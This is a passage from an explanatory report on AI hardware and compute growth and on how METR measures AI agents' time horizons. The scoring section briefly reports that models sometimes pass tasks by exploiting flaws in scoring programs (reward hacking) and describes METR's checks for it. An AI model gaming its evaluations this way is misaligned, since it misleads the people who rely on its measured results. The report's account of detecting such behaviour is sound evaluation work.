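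Going from 4-bit numbers to a single bit allows only two more halvings, and Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further". Performance can still grow somewhat after the formats stop shrinking, as more developers adopt the smaller ones. Epoch AI found that earlier formats took three to four years to spread widely. If 4-bit numbers follow the same pattern, developers will still be switching to them in 2027 or 2028.

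Larger packages can keep making individual chips faster, but cost and power use rise roughly in line with the number of dies. Running each die at higher power gets more work per dollar of hardware but usually less per watt, and it requires more cooling. Of the main sources of past gains, only increases in density improve both measures and can be repeated many times, but density now grows slowly.

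### Memory and links between chips

A chip can do arithmetic only as fast as it receives numbers from memory. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip running a language model has to read all the weights (adjustable numbers) the model uses for that token. If these fill 200 GB of a Rubin chip's memory, reading them takes about 10 milliseconds, so ordinary token-by-token generation can't exceed about 96 tokens a second for any one user, however fast the chip's arithmetic is.

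The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and applies it to all their requests. Each weight requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Rubin can do about 900 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit weight, so it has to process about 450 tokens at once to use its full computing capacity. The P100 needed about 30 at 16 bits. Serving more users doesn't help with the stored context of each conversation, which the chip has to read separately. AI agents make this worse because their contexts are very long.

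Between the P100 and Rubin, 16-bit speed grew 189-fold, doubling every 1.3 years, while memory bandwidth grew 26-fold, doubling every 2.1 years, and link bandwidth grew 19-fold, doubling every 2.4 years. Epoch AI's earlier study, which covered more chips, also found that memory bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic speed, doubling every 4.1 years rather than every 2.3. Designers have recently put more effort into memory. Since the H100, memory bandwidth has grown 5.7-fold, faster than 16-bit speed but slower than 8-bit speed.

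Large models also have to run on many chips, which must keep exchanging results. Each Rubin chip can move 19.2 TB per second to and from its own memory, 3 TB per second to and from other chips in its rack, and only 0.45 TB per second to and from the wider network, so each step is six or seven times slower than the last. Nvidia (2026) originally announced 22 TB per second for the memory and 3.6 for the links within the rack. The company has since lowered both figures but not the one for 4-bit training speed, which suggests that moving data was harder to get right than arithmetic.

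Faster memory depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory dies and connects them with thousands of vertical wires. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, and it is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that HBM and advanced packaging, rather than the computing dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the memory shortage the worst mismatch between supply and demand in his 25 years in the industry. AI demand had already raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles. In November 2026, Epoch AI still listed HBM among the main chokepoints and reported that AI chip production had not kept up with demand.

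Expensive memory could slow growth in performance per dollar even if arithmetic kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI's 49% trend wouldn't show this yet, because it ends in 2025. It also measures only peak arithmetic, so if faster memory made a chip more expensive, the trend would reflect the higher price but not the faster memory.

### How much more efficient conventional chips can get

AI chips are still very far from the thermodynamic limit on energy efficiency. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and Rubin uses more than 20 million times that for each 4-bit operation. But conventional chips can't get close to this limit, because each operation involves many bits and the chip has to charge its wires and keep its signals well above the electrical noise.

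Engineers' estimates are much lower. In 2024 Dally expected another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. That would sustain growth of 40% a year for almost seven years, until about 2031. His slides don't show how he arrived at the figure, and he assumes that better number formats can still bring gains, which Epoch AI doubts. He expects a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient, specialized models, but that is algorithmic progress rather than better hardware.

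Dally also describes a small experimental chip made on a 5 nm process, which is older than Rubin's. It reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about six times Rubin's peak efficiency, but with half of its input values set to zero and no HBM or links to other chips to power. It also ran at 0.46 volts, which limited it to about 150 MHz, compared with 1,760 MHz at full voltage. At that speed, a manufacturer would need roughly ten times as much silicon for the same throughput. Running chips this way would therefore improve performance per watt but reduce performance per dollar, which makes sense only if electricity is much scarcer than chips.

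More efficient chips also reduce only part of a data centre's electricity use. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres. Halving the energy they need for the same work would cut the total by about 20% if nothing else changed.

### Gains from the design of whole systems

Nvidia argues that the performance of the whole data centre is what matters, and it reports much larger gains for whole systems than for single chips. It says a rack of 72 Rubin chips produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as a rack of GB300s on a test of AI coding agents. Others have also measured large gains. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that a GB300 rack performed up to 65 times as well as H100s when both used 8-bit numbers. The GB300 does only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100,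 so most of that advantage must come from spending less time waiting for data.

Nvidia's "up to" 30-fold figure is for a service that gives every user 160 tokens a second. As the required speed rises, an older system can serve fewer users at once, so the newer one's relative advantage can become very large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a more representative figure, based on all the chips sold. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. Memory, links and other system improvements thus contributed an extra factor of about 1.8, which is still a large gain for one year.

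Software can also reduce waiting. The Decoder reports that Nvidia got 2.7 times as much output from the same hardware on one test after six months of software work. But a system that uses 5% of its peak arithmetic speed can improve at most 20-fold this way, and one that uses 50% can at most double its output. Further gains require faster arithmetic or a model that needs less of it.

Training has less to gain, because it processes many tokens at once and already keeps the arithmetic units much busier. Nvidia projects that training a very large model in a month would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as Blackwell chips. Each Rubin chip does 3.5 times as much 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic as the original Blackwell chip, so everything else in the system contributes a factor of only about 1.14.

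## Growth in total AI computing power and what limits it

Total AI computing power has grown much faster than performance per dollar, because companies have also spent far more on chips and trained their models for longer.

### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. In total, the compute behind leading language models has risen by a factor of about 10,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that data on closed models are scarce after early 2025, which makes the latest part of the trend less certain. In mid-2026, the largest known training run was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

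The world's stock of AI chips is easier to measure, because chip companies report their revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the stock in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. If they sell 2.5 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, in line with the recent trend, the stock will reach about 53 million by year-end.

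Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth is slowing further, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had brought in no revenue by July. Sales of Google's chips had no such lull. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

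The largest data centres have grown faster than total sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. Since August 2024, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds the record, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. That would mean a doubling time of at least ten months, so the pace will slow unless someone is building a larger site that Epoch AI has missed. Its database covers only about 44% of the world's AI compute.

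### Spending, better chips and longer training runs

When several factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Suppose compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.4. Better hardware then accounts for ln 1.4 / ln 4 = 0.24, or about a quarter of the growth. If chips stopped improving and budgets kept rising at the same rate, compute would still grow by a factor of 4/1.4 = 2.9 each year.

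The same calculation with Epoch AI's current figures, including 49% annual growth in performance per dollar, gives:

| | Growth per year | Share due to performance per dollar | Growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 4 times | 24% | 2.9 times |
| Training compute of leading models | 5 times | 25% | 3.4 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 44% | 1.7 times |

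Training compute also grows because runs last longer. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by 1.49 for better chips and 1.4 for longer runs leaves a factor of 2.4, which is roughly the annual growth in the value of the chips that a run uses at any one time. By this calculation, better chips account for 25% of the growth in compute, longer runs for 21% and more expensive clusters for 54%. Longer runs and more expensive clusters together imply that training costs grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 3.5. Epoch AI attributes a larger share of the growth in compute, about a third, to longer runs, but its figure covers the period since 2018.

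Spending has therefore driven the trend much more than Moore's law has, especially as denser transistors explain only part of the improvement in chips. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by about 3,100. The increase would still be about 430-fold if budgets and run lengths kept growing without better chips, but only sevenfold if chips alone kept improving. Companies might be less willing to raise their budgets, though, if each dollar stopped buying more computation.

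Of these three sources of growth, the lengthening of training runs will probably end first. A developer that starts training earlier must use older chips and methods. Suppose hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor of *g* a year. For a given release date, a run of *L* years uses technology that is *L* years old, so its effective compute is proportional to *L* × *g*⁻ᴸ. This is highest when *L* = 1/ln *g*. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, so *g* is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, unless developers added chips faster. A stall in hardware would lengthen the best run to about 11 months, offsetting a little of the loss.

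Leading developers have also increased their share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more per watt. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of that year. If they started with 20% and their computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled each year, they would have about 80% within five years.

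After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply. To keep the supply growing fourfold a year, capital spending on AI would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

Total AI computing power would still grow a lot if spending on chips grew more slowly. If spending had stayed at its 2025 level, better chips alone would have let the total double in 2026 and grow by another 74% in 2027.

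### A 2024 forecast of the limits

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would permit by then:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
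| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency is the time chips need to finish one step and exchange results before starting the next. Adding chips can't remove latency, but it allows much larger training runs than the other constraints do. The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely feasible, and that power would probably become the limit first, followed by chips.

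Training compute seems to have kept up with this forecast. The largest known training run in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 used ten times as much a year later. The forecast's target is 400 times larger than Grok 4's run. If training compute grows four- or fivefold a year from mid-2025, it would reach that target during 2029.

### Chips and memory

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI projected that the number of AI dies produced would rise by 30–100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. At those rates, the total computing power of new chips would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. The actual factor, 2.5, is in the upper half of that range.

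Manufacturers achieved this even though memory and packaging were in short supply. The study had predicted both shortages. By its calculation, the 2 million H100s forecast for 2024 would need only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. AI companies could therefore outbid phone makers for wafers, but they had to wait for new packaging lines and memory factories. High-bandwidth memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

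A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the supply, the world would need about 100 million. At the current rate of growth, the stock will pass that number in 2027, or in 2028 if annual sales stop growing after 2026. This comparison slightly overstates the supply, because Epoch AI now rates chips by their 8-bit speed, while the study used 16-bit speeds, which have improved less. But the supply still looks sufficient for the forecast, provided that developers don't need too many chips to serve users.

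Chinese companies face a much tighter limit. Huawei cleared the land for its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later, so construction was about as fast as in the United States. But the site had only 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Another building, due to open in late December, should bring it to 104,000, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger provides about half as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's data centres did at the end of 2025.

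Huawei's main problem is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, so the gap in total computing power will narrow only from about 200-fold to 100-fold. Horinger is good evidence that land, buildings and electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. It is less informative about developers elsewhere, who can buy from Nvidia and Google.

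### Power and permits

The 2024 study based its estimate of power demand on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 GPUs. Each GPU needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. The study projected that by 2030 chips would become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double their output per watt, and runs would last three times as long. These changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI later extrapolated that the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts.

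The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, so the main difficulty in supplying 6 or 9 GW is getting it to the right places in time. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but large transformers can take two years to arrive. New power plants have recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and transmission lines take about ten years to complete. Paying for the electricity is easier. The study estimated that even if developers had to fund all the new power plants themselves, power would add only about 40% to the cost of their chips by 2030.

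Power capacity has since grown much faster than the study assumed. The study projected that US data centres would have about 30 GW for AI in 2030, based on growth of 47% a year. OpenAI's capacity has been tripling every year, and the company expects to have more than 10 GW in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. It also reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

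Developers have got around local limits partly by using many sites. The cloud company Fluidstack is leasing 1.43 GW across five data centres to house new chips for Anthropic. Most of these data centres are leased from different developers, who had already secured land, permits and grid connections. Spreading a single training run across sites is harder but feasible with enough fibre-optic cable between them, according to the study, and Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way.

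Disputes and permits can cause further delays. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that Amazon had arranged to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. Political opposition can also block or delay power plants, gas pipelines and transmission lines. Large data centres take about two years to build, so new disputes would mainly affect capacity due after 2028.

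### Training data

Developers usually increase the size of a model and its training data together. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, or adjustable numbers. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the public web contains about 500 trillion distinct tokens, more than 30 times the largest known training set. That is enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × (2.5 × 10¹³) × (5 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of the forecast for 2030.

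Images and video might triple the usable data. Because the model would grow too, this would allow training runs about ten times as large, but it is unclear how much images and video would help with reasoning. The study's range for data spans more than three orders of magnitude, making data the least certain of the four constraints.

Models can also produce training data. The study estimated from earlier results on step-by-step reasoning that generating the data would take about as much computation as training on it. This would double total compute, which is only about five months of growth at the current rate. By 2024, nobody had shown that this worked for pretraining at the largest scale, and models trained heavily on their own outputs can get worse. When answers are easy to check, reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem. A data shortage is therefore more likely to slow progress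 on tasks that are hard to check than to stop training compute from growing.

### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the other large cloud companies will spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and still can't meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Worldwide, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. In June, Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep increasing their spending, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

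Revenue is the best argument that this growth can continue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that a model earning over $20 billion in its first year might persuade investors to fund much larger training runs. But some of the revenue growth may come from customers adopting coding agents for the first time, and that can't last indefinitely. If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the current world economy in about six years.

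Revenue growth may have slowed a little during 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled their combined annualized revenue in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, but took around four months to double it again. You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take this comparison literally. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. That figure overstates Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

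The larger risk is the companies' planned spending. OpenAI's capital plan involves around $600 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). That is about 15 times its annualized revenue in August. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and that spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The two companies can keep this up only if their revenue keeps growing quickly for years or they raise much more money.

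Lenders have so far been willing to help pay for more computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. The largest part is $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, which a separate company owns and leases to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it will then cover most of what is still owed on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last.

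Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for 2026, but lenders took only 13% of the risk on the chips without Broadcom's support. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. If each gigawatt needed as much support, Broadcom's exposure could reach $580 billion before repayments. A slump in AI would also hurt Broadcom's business just when lenders were calling on it to pay.

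The Information instead describes capital, rather than compute, as "emerging as the primary bottleneck". It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that find it harder to borrow than Google does. But the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that many customers had the money to rent more chips than were available.

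### Lead times

Edelman and Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, argue that growth will slow even if no constraint is absolute. Investors don't know how much a much larger supply of compute would earn, so they increase it in steps of perhaps tenfold and look at the returns before paying for the next step. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger orders require building things that smaller orders could take for granted:

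| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

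Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. When they wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the company would own a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but they expect longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

That five-year delay requires the waiting times to accumulate, with investors holding back each new round until they have seen the results of the previous one. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps. If each step only took a year longer to deliver, the cluster would arrive less than two years late. Edelman and Ho also acknowledge that the effect may be smaller, and in that passage they give the added lead time as eight months per tenfold increase rather than a year.

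In 2026, lenders paid for Anthropic's data centres before construction began. In April, the company signed further multi-gigawatt agreements with Amazon and Google. Quartz reports that one of Anthropic's deals will provide about 3.5 GW, starting in 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That growth is faster than the 2.2-fold trend that Edelman and Ho expected to slow.

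Some data centre projects have moved faster than expected. Hyperion's completion date was previously given as late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, while a data centre of that size typically takes one to two years.

Their argument is stronger for chip factories, which companies can't build in a few months. Edelman and Ho estimate that a $300 billion investment in compute could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips, whereas TSMC made 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If new leading-edge factories take four to five years to build, the supply of chips around 2030 depends on what TSMC and the memory makers decide to build now. They have to decide before anyone knows whether AI revenue will justify the investment, and they have good reason to be cautious because an unused factory is very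 expensive.

Ordering in advance would also delay a slowdown. Companies that commit money years ahead can't easily cut back when revenue falls short, so data centres would keep opening for a year or two after new orders stopped. Total computing power could still grow quickly during that time.

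## How METR measures a time horizon

Analysts can count chips and FLOP, but AI ability has no natural unit, so METR measures it in human time. It times experts on a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each agent's results to find its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR has since changed the tasks much more than the method.

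METR wanted a scale that could cover very different models. GPT-2 (2019) would fail nearly everything on a modern test of coding agents, and a modern agent would succeed at everything GPT-2 could do. The time a task takes a person works as a common scale only if models succeed less often on longer tasks. This is true of METR's tasks, where the logarithm of human time explains about 80% of the variation in models' average success rate. It isn't true of every set of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and a model's chance of completing it. METR has no explanation for that result.

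### The tasks

The first suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, METR's collection of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. It needed them to measure models from before 2023, which could complete few longer tasks.

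In one of the shortest tasks, which takes three seconds, the agent picks out the shell script from four file names, such as "run.sh" and "run.txt". In a 56-minute task, it writes a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. In an eight-hour task, it writes custom GPU code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a 30-fold improvement while keeping everything the program already does. Kwa and colleagues judge that the shortest tasks someone might pay for as separate jobs take about an hour.

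Every task is a single, self-contained piece of work whose result a computer can score. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

### Timing the experts

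METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asked them to work as fast as they could and paid extra for speed or success. For the first suite, they made just over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. METR estimates that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher across the suite.

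METR leaves out failed human attempts when it measures task lengths. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is still some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, and counting it would increase the measured lengths. Hiring faster people, such as engineers at leading AI companies, would reduce them. Choices like these can easily change a horizon by 25% or more, but they don't change the doubling time if they change every length by the same factor.

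How long a task takes depends even more on whether the person already knows the project. METR tested this on a few problems from its own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour task on METR's scale is therefore two hours of work for a freelancer or a new employee. At those ratios, someone who knew the code well might need only 7 to 24 minutes.

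METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the times. METR (2026) checked the accuracy of such estimates on tasks that had both an estimate and later timings. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, as judged from the timings. A single person's time was only slightly more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three, but averaging several people's times reduces that error.

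### Running and scoring the agents

For each new model, METR first chooses a scaffold and uses a small set of practice tasks to fix technical problems. It then runs the agent several times on every task in the main suite. Kwa and colleagues did about eight runs per task, and METR now reports doing six. Each run continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens. In theory the process takes about a day, but breakdowns and checks stretch it to at least one or two weeks.

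METR turns every result into a pass or a fail. For tasks that produce a score, a pass means reaching a threshold score. For HCAST, the threshold is the target score METR gave the human experts. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores where necessary. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish, since too low a limit would make it look less capable than it is.

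### Fitting the curve

METR now has a success rate for each agent on each task and a human time for each task. It fits a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. For a task of length *t*, the predicted chance of success is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), where *x* = *b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *x* is zero and the chance of success is one half. (METR uses natural logarithms, which changes only the scale of *b*.) The method comes from psychometrics, the science of testing people. Psychometric tests usually infer a question's difficulty from how many people get it wrong, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it.

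Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.5. To find its 80% horizon, note that an 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the odds are exp(*x*), so *x* must be ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.5 gives 2.77, the number of times to halve 12 hours. The answer is about 1 hour 45 minutes. The same curve gives a prediction for any length:

| Task length | Predicted success rate |
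|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1 hour 45 minutes | 80% |
| 6 hours | 62% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 38% |
| 48 hours | 27% |

With these numbers, the curve is very gradual. An agent would still complete more than a quarter of tasks four times as long as its horizon, and it would fail one in seven tasks that take an hour. The numbers are realistic. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so its slope was a little shallower than this one.

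METR fits only *h* and *b* for each agent and calculates every other horizon from them, including the 80% horizon, so results on tasks of every length affect both the 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose a new model does better on very long tasks, and the fit doubles *h* to 24 hours but lowers *b* to 0.35. The 80% horizon then falls from 1 hour 45 minutes to about 1 hour 32 minutes, even if the model got no worse at tasks of that length.

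METR found a case of this when it took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although the new record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make it fit poorly and lead to a flatter curve. Changing those failures to successes allowed a steeper curve. METR had also been flattening its curves by mistake because its calculation included a term that penalized steep slopes. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

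A more flexible curve would make the two horizons less dependent on each other, but METR says it has too few tasks to fit one. For the same reason, it doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The curve in the example would put that horizon at about 74 seconds, but the figure is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring it directly would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

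The 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, some with as many as 20 members. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than 16 times.

To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resamples its data, drawing first task families, then tasks within them, then runs, and fits the curve again each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. Most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks. A sample with many hard tasks lowers every model's horizon at once, so METR can be somewhat more confident that one model is ahead of another than about either model's horizon. To get the doubling time, METR plots each horizon on a logarithmic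 scale against the date the developer announced the model, and fits a straight line.

### How the suites have changed

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 because models were running out of tasks they couldn't do.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step software tasks | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
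| Of these, tasks that people had completed under timed conditions | 6 | 5 |

METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It also revised the instructions or the human time for another 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that made cheating easy. It kept about 85% of the suite private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. At the same time, METR replaced its own software for running the agents with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute. This change had little effect on the results.

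Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks, fewer than before, so the part of the scale that matters most for new models now depended mainly on researchers' estimates of how long the tasks take people.

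Changing the tasks also changed the measured horizons of existing models, even though the models themselves were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in how difficulty relates to length, and calls the new suite an improvement. Because a horizon depends on the suite used to measure it, comparing figures from different suites can create apparent progress or hide real progress.

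Even the new suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. The third suite, Time Horizon 2, added much longer tasks in November. Newsroom America describes the times humans need to complete them as estimates.

Estimates of human time are hard to avoid for tasks this long. METR counts a month of full-time work as 167 hours, so 15 attempts at a one-month task would take about as much time as all the human attempts behind the first suite. Some of the 15 would probably fail. But the estimates could all be wrong in the same direction. If people needed half as long as estimated for the longest tasks, the measured horizons of the best models would be about twice as long as they should be. Older models' horizons would be unaffected, because METR measures those models mostly on tasks with human timings, so progress would look faster than it was. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this problem before the third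 suite came out.

The November evaluations also included open-ended work that a computer can't easily score. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are closer to real research, but they don't fit the method well, because it needs a clear pass or fail for each task and a record of how long it takes a human. Kinniment and colleagues included the phrase "getting harder to measure" in the title of their account of the results.

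### What a time horizon doesn't mean

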